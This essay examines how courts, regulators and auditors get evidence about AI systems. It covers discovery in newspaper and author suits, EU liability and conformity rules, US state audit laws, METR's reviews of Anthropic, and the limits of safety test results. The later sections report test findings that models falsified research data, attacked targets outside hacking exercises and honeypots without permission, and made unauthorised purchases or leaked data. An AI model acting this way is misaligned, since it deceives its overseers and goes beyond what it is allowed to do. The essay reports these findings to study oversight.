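OpenAI let experts for the newspapers suing it search its training data for the newspapers' articles on two virtual machines in a closed environment, rather than handing the data over. The experts had spent more than 150 hours on this when, on 14 November 2024, their programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the machine had been handled. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the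 newspapers could no longer rely on it to trace where their articles had been used.

The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny copying, which OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million requests. According to Cen and colleagues, the dispute ended in a compromise under which OpenAI searches for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This moves most of the work to OpenAI, which knows the data. The search will miss paraphrases, and may miss short quotations and articles that another website republished.

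The chat logs were harder to get. In November 2024 the newspapers learned that OpenAI had not been preserving ChatGPT's outputs since the case began. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost, but the parties later agreed to end this general duty on 26 September. OpenAI kept what it had already saved and continued to preserve logs connected with the newspapers' websites.

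On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and education customers. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only those that involved the claimants' work. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

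The conversations that look irrelevant matter because nobody can calculate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles without them. If it did so in one conversation out of 10,000, a full sample of 20 million would contain about 2,000 examples and show how rare they were, which could help either side. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang thought conversations without the claimants' content could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

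Wang addressed privacy by reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, requiring OpenAI to remove identifying details, and keeping what remained under a protective order. These are substantial safeguards, though people put revealing details in their conversations and no user had a say. OpenAI's concern for privacy would have been more persuasive if the company had not trained its models on people's conversations.

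In March 2026 Wang went further, ordering OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and 88 million outputs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The older outputs are valuable because they can show protected text that the filter would now block. She postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI, and the court had not yet ruled on whether the company had infringed copyright.

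Discovery depends on how well a company searches its own records, as claimants found in a similar case against Meta. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused the company of training its Llama models on pirated books. A Meta witness testified that the company could find no evidence of what it had downloaded, but logs of the downloads turned up in April 2025. The authors learned of an internal database recording approvals to use pirate sites only because a document linked to it. The judge ordered further searches in November 2025, but he had already ruled for Meta on fair use, partly because the authors had not proved harm to the market for their books.

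### Exchanging one kind of access for another

Cen and colleagues argue that claimants can often prove the same point in several ways, although disputes over access often focus on one object, such as the source code. Good documentation and enough computing power to run tests may make up for limited access to a model. A company that refuses to release a dataset might allow supervised searches, as OpenAI eventually did. This arrangement gives the claimant usable evidence while protecting what the company values most.

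They propose a three-part test that judges could apply under existing rules. It works as follows in the Workday case.

The judge first compares what each side has in seven areas where they are often unequal, such as data, logs and expertise. The request fails if the applicants could already prove their claim, or if they could not prove it even with everything Workday has. The applicants have their rejections, while Workday has the software, the servers and the staff who understand them. With Workday's records, the applicants could calculate rejection rates by age, so the request passes this step.

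The judge next sets a baseline, which is the least access that would let the applicants reproduce the discrimination they allege. Cen and colleagues suggest what this might be in a hiring case: the ability to run test applications through the software, information on how employers used it and perhaps an anonymised sample of real applications. A request for anything else passes only if it offers at least as much benefit for each unit of risk:

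requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk

The benefit is what the applicants would have to spend to get equivalent access on their own. The risk is the harm Workday might suffer, multiplied by its likelihood. The figures below are invented.

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $2 million | $200,000 | 10 | Allowed |
| Baseline plus scores and outcomes by age | $3 million | $250,000 | 12 | Allowed |
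| Complete source code | $5 million | $2 million | 2.5 | Refused |

Finally, Workday can offer a substitute if it would let the applicants prove the same thing and has at least as good a ratio. Its training data would not qualify, because the applicants could not calculate rejection rates from them. Having a neutral expert calculate those rates on Workday's own servers would probably qualify. Workday could even refuse all access and let the jury assume the worst about what it is hiding.

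The test's best feature is that it requires the judge to weigh secrecy as a risk, so a company cannot settle the question by calling something a trade secret. The baseline also guarantees some access to anyone who passes the first step, which would break the circle in many cases.

The arithmetic is less convincing. In the table, the value of disclosing the source code exceeds the risk by $3 million, compared with $2.75 million for the scores, yet the code fails the test. Because the test uses a ratio, it favours small, safe requests even where a larger one would do more good. Workday would also supply most of the information about its own risk, and would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. In the first step, the judge must predict whether the applicants could prove their case with full access, although Cen and colleagues concede elsewhere in the paper that nobody can know this in advance.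 Judges would do better to use the test as a list of questions than as a calculation.

### Where access led to change

The Idaho case *K.W. v. Armstrong* comes closest to showing that production works. People with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that had cut their care budgets without explanation. The state had to produce the formula, its training data and each person's inputs and results. Cen and colleagues report that the claimants also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, and learned that the state had never done any. In 2016 the court ordered the state to redesign the tool, test it regularly and let people see the material behind their budgets.

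Houston's teachers won a change in dismissal policy even though their expert couldn't reproduce the scores used to judge them. The school district had used secret software to score teachers by their pupils' test results and dismissed some of those with low scores. Under a protective order, the expert saw much more of the code than any teacher could, but each score depended on data about every other teacher. The judge left the trade secrets protected and reasoned that the proper remedy for a policy of basing dismissals on secret software was to overturn the policy. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

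The decisive evidence against Michigan's automated fraud findings came from outside the lawsuits over them. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% involved no fraud. Michigan suspended the automated findings as part of a settlement in 2017, and in 2024 it paid $20 million to about 3,000 people. Four people shared $180,000 in the case with the most extensive discovery, which was against the contractors who built the system.

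Public bodies used all three systems, and the US Constitution requires those bodies to give people a fair procedure. The Houston teachers could therefore win by showing that nobody was able to check their scores. A claimant against a private company like Workday cannot make that argument and must usually prove the discrimination itself, so a refusal to produce the records hurts her much more.

### Europe's penalty for refusing

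The European Union has given companies a stronger reason to cooperate. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless.

Suppose an insulin pump uses AI to set each dose, and a patient suffers an overdose. She must first present enough facts and evidence, such as her medical records and the pump's display history, to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can take steps to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective, and the manufacturer must produce evidence if it wants to disprove this.

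Even when the manufacturer cooperates, the technology may be so complex that a patient would still face excessive difficulty in proving her case. She then need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court will presume it, though the manufacturer can again rebut the presumption. This would help someone like the Houston teachers' expert, who received the code but could not make use of it.

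US judges can also let a jury draw conclusions against a party that withholds or destroys evidence, but they have more discretion. For lost electronic records, the federal rules allow this only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The European presumption requires no proof of intent. But claimants must still make a plausible case before they see the manufacturer's records, which can be hard to do without those records. How hard it is will depend on how much national courts demand at that stage.

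Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for discrimination alone, so a rejected job applicant cannot use it. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems, including hiring software, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

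## Signed declarations and independent audits

Discovery usually starts after harm has occurred, but an attestation is supposed to come earlier. Someone signs a statement that a system or company meets a requirement, either before the company sells the system or once a year while people use it. An insider knows the facts but has an interest in the answer, while an outsider may have no such interest but needs the company's cooperation to learn the facts. European law relies mainly on insiders, and Illinois has become the first US state to require attestation by outsiders for frontier developers.

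### Europe's declaration of conformity

The EU AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. For most of these uses, the developer assesses its own product under a procedure called internal control. The developer checks that its quality management meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that it designs and monitors the product as the documentation describes. It then issues a signed EU declaration of conformity, which names the signatory and states that the declaration is issued under the developer's sole responsibility.

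Outside assessors have a small role. An independent testing body must help assess some biometric systems, mainly when the developer has not fully applied recognised technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval procedure, which often also involves an outside body.

The company that sells the ranking software in the earlier example would have to declare that it had examined its training data for bias, that the software reached an "appropriate" level of accuracy and that a person could oversee it. These are design rules, so the declaration covers more than a frontier developer's claim to follow its own framework. But the Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and the company decides for itself whether a ratio of 0.75 complies with the rules. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, and a company that follows the officially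 recognised ones is legally presumed to comply.

Delays to those standards were a main reason for postponing the duties. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the starting date for hiring software and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It will be some time before anyone can say how truthful the declarations are.

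National regulators can demand the documentation behind a declaration, and The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes a cheap way to test that documentation. A reviewer picks one real case and asks the organisation to reconstruct it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. For a rejected job applicant, the file would contain her data and score, the time of each step, the software version and settings in use at the time, the source of the information that shaped the result, and the name of the person responsible for reviewing it. Failure to produce this file would not prove that the company discriminated, but it would give the regulator good reason to distrust the company's declaration.

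### Executives who sign the accounts

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. They must also have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and about any fraud by managers. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully.

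The declaration required by the EU's AI Act also names a person, but the Act's fines fall on the developer, which is nearly always a company. In addition to a signature, Sarbanes-Oxley requires outside auditors to examine the internal controls of larger companies, and a public board inspects the auditors.

A signature seems to do little without those checks. In summer 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no sign that investors treated the sworn statements as news. Investors may already have known which companies to distrust, so this is weak evidence about whether executives became more careful.

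Prosecutors also found the signature hard to use. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Scrushy said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Many executives now ask the managers below them to sign their own certificates. This spreads the blame, but it also means somebody has to ask each manager whether the figures are right.

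An executive could similarly sign a safety framework to certify facts they can check, such as whether the promised tests took place and whether staff objected to a release. A signature would add much less assurance to a statement that catastrophic risk is low, because a careful executive and a careless one could both sign it honestly.

### Lawyers who certify their filings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked what it drafted. Other judges issued similar orders. Federal rules already made lawyers responsible for what they sign, so the certificate only reminded them of that duty and made excuses harder.

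Nobody has shown that these certificates reduced the number of false citations. A public database of such cases, kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, had passed 1,000 entries worldwide by spring 2026, although lawyers were also using AI far more by then. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration whenever a filing contains AI-generated text, but lawyers who don't check their citations may not bother to declare their AI use. In *Hussein v. Canada* (2025), the lawyer admitted to using an AI tool only after the court had pressed him repeatedly.

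The certificates make the signer responsible for errors. This is fair to lawyers, who can look up a case in minutes, but it would be unfair to a hospital recruiter who had to certify that a ranking was unbiased, because she could not check it without the supplier's records.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The Act uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53. Each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one.

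The auditor judges whether the company has substantially complied with the Act and assesses the internal controls meant to ensure that it does. Because the Act requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, much of the audit will involve comparing a company's conduct with its own promises. An auditor could therefore approve a company whose framework accepts far too much risk. An audit would still have been useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone outside OpenAI would have had to read the disputed clause, decide whether the company had departed from it and sign a report of the finding.

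The Illinois law gives auditors access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require them to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Cybergenetics offered Pickett's experts access on similar terms, along with a large automatic liability, and a New Jersey court found that those terms made a meaningful review impossible. An Illinois auditor who finds the conditions unworkable will have to negotiate with the client.

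The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, any conflicts of interest, and every material deviation from the Act and the reasons for it. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive a redacted copy, so the company removes what it considers sensitive before even the state reads the report. However, the company must keep the full text for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

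A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A critical report matters mainly because it gives the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the Act, a list of deviations to investigate. It does not stop the company from releasing a model.

Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace it the next year. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of candidates, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. Levi and colleagues note that the work must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards cover how to plan and document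 an audit, but they do not set an acceptable level of risk from an AI model.

Federal law could replace the Illinois requirements, but probably not with weaker ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that companies may follow an equivalent federal standard instead, but only if it requires audits that are at least as rigorous.

### California prepares standards and auditors

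On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 deals with what auditors should look for.

According to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a July bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state commission will write two kinds of standard. Auditors applying the minimum compliance standard check whether a system meets state law. Auditors applying the advanced safety standard judge safety itself, by checking whether the system goes substantially beyond state law and whether its level of risk is appropriate given its purpose, its likely misuse and the people it affects. Auditors who show that they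 can apply the advanced standard may become "independent verification organizations", which the committee calls super-auditors.

The July version of SB 813 set out how to audit a system but did not require any company to be audited, and a company was not liable merely for missing a standard. Developers who expect a bad result can therefore avoid an audit, much as employers in New York can withhold a damaging bias audit. The law may be most useful as preparation for the Illinois duty. The commission must exist by 1 July 2027, six months before that duty begins, and its standards could give auditors in Illinois the criteria they lack.

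California also plans to check the auditors. The commission will write procedures for suspending or removing an auditor from the registry for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor records. Confidentiality could still keep a serious finding from the public, and an auditor who discovered a danger might have to wait for the regulator to ask before reporting it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* describes a 2025 version of that bill that would let auditors disclose a client's secrets in limited circumstances, such as with the client's written permission, under a subpoena or in answer to a regulator's official inquiry.

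### Evaluators assigned by the state

California's ASSURE Act (AB 1), which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would change who chooses the evaluator. According to her office's summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the state would assign evaluators to work inside every company that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.

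Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) adds that the bill lowers the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and treats self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release.

If the bill passes in this form, evaluators would check whether a model is dangerous as well as whether its developer had kept its promises, and officials could act on the findings before anyone was hurt. That is a much stronger arrangement than the one in Illinois. It would also rely heavily on the Office of Emergency Services, a disaster-response agency that would have to understand a technical warning and decide, perhaps within hours, whether to halt a product worth billions of dollars. An unnecessary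 halt would be expensive, and officials who feared ordering one might wait too long.

The bill has powerful supporters, including Attorney General Rob Bonta. The industry may also oppose it less strongly than it opposed SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a June essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and for power to block the release of unsafe models. But Newsweek reports that a draft federal law would override state rules on model development for three years.

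A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers report every month how they divide their computing power among research, reducing risks and serving customers, and would require independent verification of those reports. An auditor could check them against usage records, which is far easier than judging whether a model is safe.

### How much the auditor examined

Auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. In finance, they can give reasonable or limited assurance, and many readers would not notice the difference. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has tested enough evidence to state that the accounts are fair. An auditor who gives limited assurance has mostly asked questions and compared figures, and reports only that they found no sign that the accounts were wrong.

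The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a similar scale for AI in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors work for a limited time with limited access, as the better outside evaluators already do, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At the second, they see more private information and depend less on the company's statements. The third requires stronger independent checks against deception. At the fourth, verification is continuous and strong enough to catch deliberate deception, so rival governments could rely on it in a treaty. The proposal recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

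An auditor of the hospital's ranking software might begin by calculating the impact ratio from a file the supplier chose. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would draw their own sample from the hospital's records and question the engineers. In the most demanding audit, they would watch the live system and confirm that the supplier sold the same version it tested.

The assurance level describes how far a reader can trust the auditor's conclusion, but not what the auditor was asked to check. An Illinois auditor could establish beyond doubt that a company had followed its framework even if the framework was poor.

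### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, has also reviewed several risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. In May, METR (2026) examined part of the February report and agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that had too few respondents and asked overly crude questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached its own conclusion partly from other tests of the model. An auditor who could only approve or reject the conclusion would have approved it, and readers would not have learned how weak the argument was.

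Anthropic has given METR different terms for different reviews. The table compares METR's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR examined | Anthropic's control over the text |
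|---|---|---|---|
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | Company answers, scores on 212 benchmarks, an interview and 10 business days of testing | Could review and edit it |
| October | Misalignment section of the August risk report | The internal version of the report alone | Could redact it or veto publication |
| November | Whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact information that was not public |

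Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and METR did not change its conclusions. But a right to veto can influence a reviewer even if it is never used. The November terms at least let METR tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

The November work included a check on Anthropic's public account. In its public August report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly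 two" would have informed readers better. The public statement omitted how close the estimate was to two, though it was not false.

Anthropic's safety policy uses accelerating research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it had based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing does not prove that the review caused the announcement.

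METR's second November document tried to measure the acceleration directly, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

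METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on that share. In informal polls, they had said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. An outside assessment was useful here because staff had such a strong impression of their own speed.

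Outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, which a government deciding how soon to act would most want to read.

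METR also depended on what Anthropic was willing to show it. The company could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. On the institute's scale, the assessment probably falls between the first and second levels. It went much deeper than an ordinary outside test, but was not designed to catch a company that was trying to deceive METR.

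Anthropic is offering independent evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people were working in Anthropic's offices. The company kept the right to require some redactions. Its proposal for regulation, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, would let evaluators publish almost anything except confidential information and have them comment on whether a company's redactions were appropriate. The exception for confidential information is wide enough to cover much of what Anthropic removed in November.

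A better solution would be to give the full assessment to a public body that had to keep it secret. Illinois missed this opportunity because the state receives only a redacted copy. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the company, which would turn a voluntary attestation into evidence production.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, only free use of its models, so it did not have the conflict of interest that Illinois will create when companies pay their auditors. But METR could do the work only because Anthropic invited it, and a company that dislikes a review can decline to arrange another.

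### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on that conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private environmental auditor every year. As in Illinois, each plant chose and paid its auditor. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions and waste water, and sent a report to the state regulator, which could close a plant or have its utilities cut off.

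Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on an experiment, which they described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

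- the experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements;
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' readings; and
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot from their chimneys. The repeat readings put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

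Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once. They reported more truthfully at plants the experimenters had assigned them to, but continued to understate pollution at plants that had hired them. They clearly knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing to underreport it.

The plants responded by polluting less. An independent team later measured both groups and found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a moderate drop compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

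The experiment introduced several changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment alone might have done less, because an auditor with a low fixed fee and no fear of a repeat visit could save money by inventing the readings. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) suggests that more inspection is not enough either. It reports a related experiment in Gujarat in which the regulator more than doubled its inspections of a random group of plants, with little effect on average pollution.

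### Few clients and few auditors

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois will charge large frontier developers a fee to cover the cost of running its law, and it could collect the auditors' fees the same way. ASSURE would let the state assign evaluators, so a company could not shop for a lenient one. It should also prevent the company from deciding how much evaluators earn or whether they return.

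Random assignment would work less well here than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many auditors, so an auditor who offended one plant could find work at others. Only a handful of companies train frontier models at the scale these laws cover. If there were only three competent auditors, each company would soon know all of them, and an auditor with two clients could hardly risk losing one. The same few people also turn up repeatedly. In 2026, for example, METR investigated both OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's research. Auditors might also hope for a job at the companies they examine, and paying them from a central fund would not change that.

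Changing auditors frequently would also cause problems. METR needed eleven weeks to study one question at one company, so a new team every year would spend much of its time learning where to look. Each change would expose the company's secrets to another group of people, who might audit its rivals next. Fixed terms of a few years, which neither side could extend or cut short, would be a reasonable compromise.

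The repeat readings are the hardest part to transfer to AI audits. An engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney and compare the two numbers. A second team could and should repeat METR's calculation of 1.9 from the same scores. But it could not use a repeat reading to check the guess that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, or the judgement that catastrophic risk is low, because nobody has a true figure for either. A bonus for accuracy would make no sense there, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward conformity.

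Hiring software resembles the Gujarat case much more closely. New York has many employers and several auditors, the employers pay for the audits, and others can recalculate an impact ratio. The Comptroller's staff have already shown that a second review can find much that the first missed. The city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and recalculate a sample of their ratios from the original records. Unlike Gujarat's regulator, which already knew which plants had to be audited, the city would also have to find the employers that never commission an audit.

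## What test results can and cannot establish

Recalculating an impact ratio confirms a fact about applicants the software has already ranked. Developers and auditors use safety tests of advanced models for something harder, predicting what a model will do with tasks nobody has given it yet. The prediction depends on three inferences: from the tasks in the test to all the tasks people will set, from the version tested to the version in use, and from behaviour during a test to behaviour outside it. Any of these inferences can fail even when the testers are honest and report every result.

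### From sampled tasks to all tasks

Suppose a model passes all of n tests. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound because a model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such test runs.

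After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If people then use the model ten million times, that rate would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 30,000. To bring the bound down to one expected failure in ten million uses, testers would need 30 million trials without a failure.

This calculation applies to results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. That result gives a bound of 0.015%, or 1,500 failures in ten million uses, but only for prompts that include the explanation. Without the explanation, the rate Apollo observed would produce 17,000 failures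 in ten million uses.

The calculation assumes that testers draw their trials at random from the uses they want to predict, and that one failure does not make another more likely. Neither assumption holds in practice. Test tasks are often variations on a few scenarios, and 1,000 trials based on 30 scenarios may be little more informative than 30 trials, which would put the bound near 10%. One failure can also lead to others, because a user who finds a prompt that defeats a safeguard can reuse it and share it. For example, about 700 agents joined the Hugging Face attack through a shared message board, so their failures were not independent.

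Small differences in the wording of a test's instructions can matter more than the number of trials. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A tester who ran only the more explicit version 100 times would have had about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

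OpenAI ran its own test of similar conduct. It gave models very difficult hacking problems and planted a honeypot, an easier target that they had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4% of the time at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in "0% of cases" in this test. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the system card's warnings, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The British result, which is in the same system card, shows why the warning was necessary.

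Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, because developers often choose tasks likely to provoke failures. Such tests are better for comparing two models on the same tasks than for estimating how often either will fail. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore better supported than any estimate of Astra's failure rate.

### From the tested version to the version in use

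Outside evaluators often receive a model before its developer has finished it. For example, Apollo spent three days testing what OpenAI called a near-final, representative version of Astra. The product people use also includes instructions, filters and monitors, which can change the results considerably. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harmful outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in 18.8% of tests. When OpenAI added its standard policy on asking for the user's approval, the figure fell to 8.0%. A hospital that built its own product on the model without that policy could not rely on the lower figure.

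One model can also be sold as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The safeguards in an earlier version, Fable 5, interfered with outside testers' work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, some flagged tasks went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a separate log recorded the switch. Testers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback to the older model. Testers had to decide whether to measure the model alone or the product with its refusals and substitutions. Both are legitimate, but a score is hard to interpret unless the tester specifies which one it measures.

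Safeguards can change soon after release. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) drew attention to a passage in the Fable 5 system card about Anthropic deliberately making the model less effective at helping to build frontier models. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that on 11 June, two days after publication, the company changed how these safeguards behaved and rewrote their description. Test results from the first two days may therefore not apply to the later product.

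This inference is the easiest of the three to fix. A developer can repeat the important tests after each significant change, hardware can help prove which version ran, and medical regulators already agree to some changes to devices in advance. None of this requires new science, though repeating a large set of tests for every small update would be expensive.

### From behaviour under test to behaviour outside it

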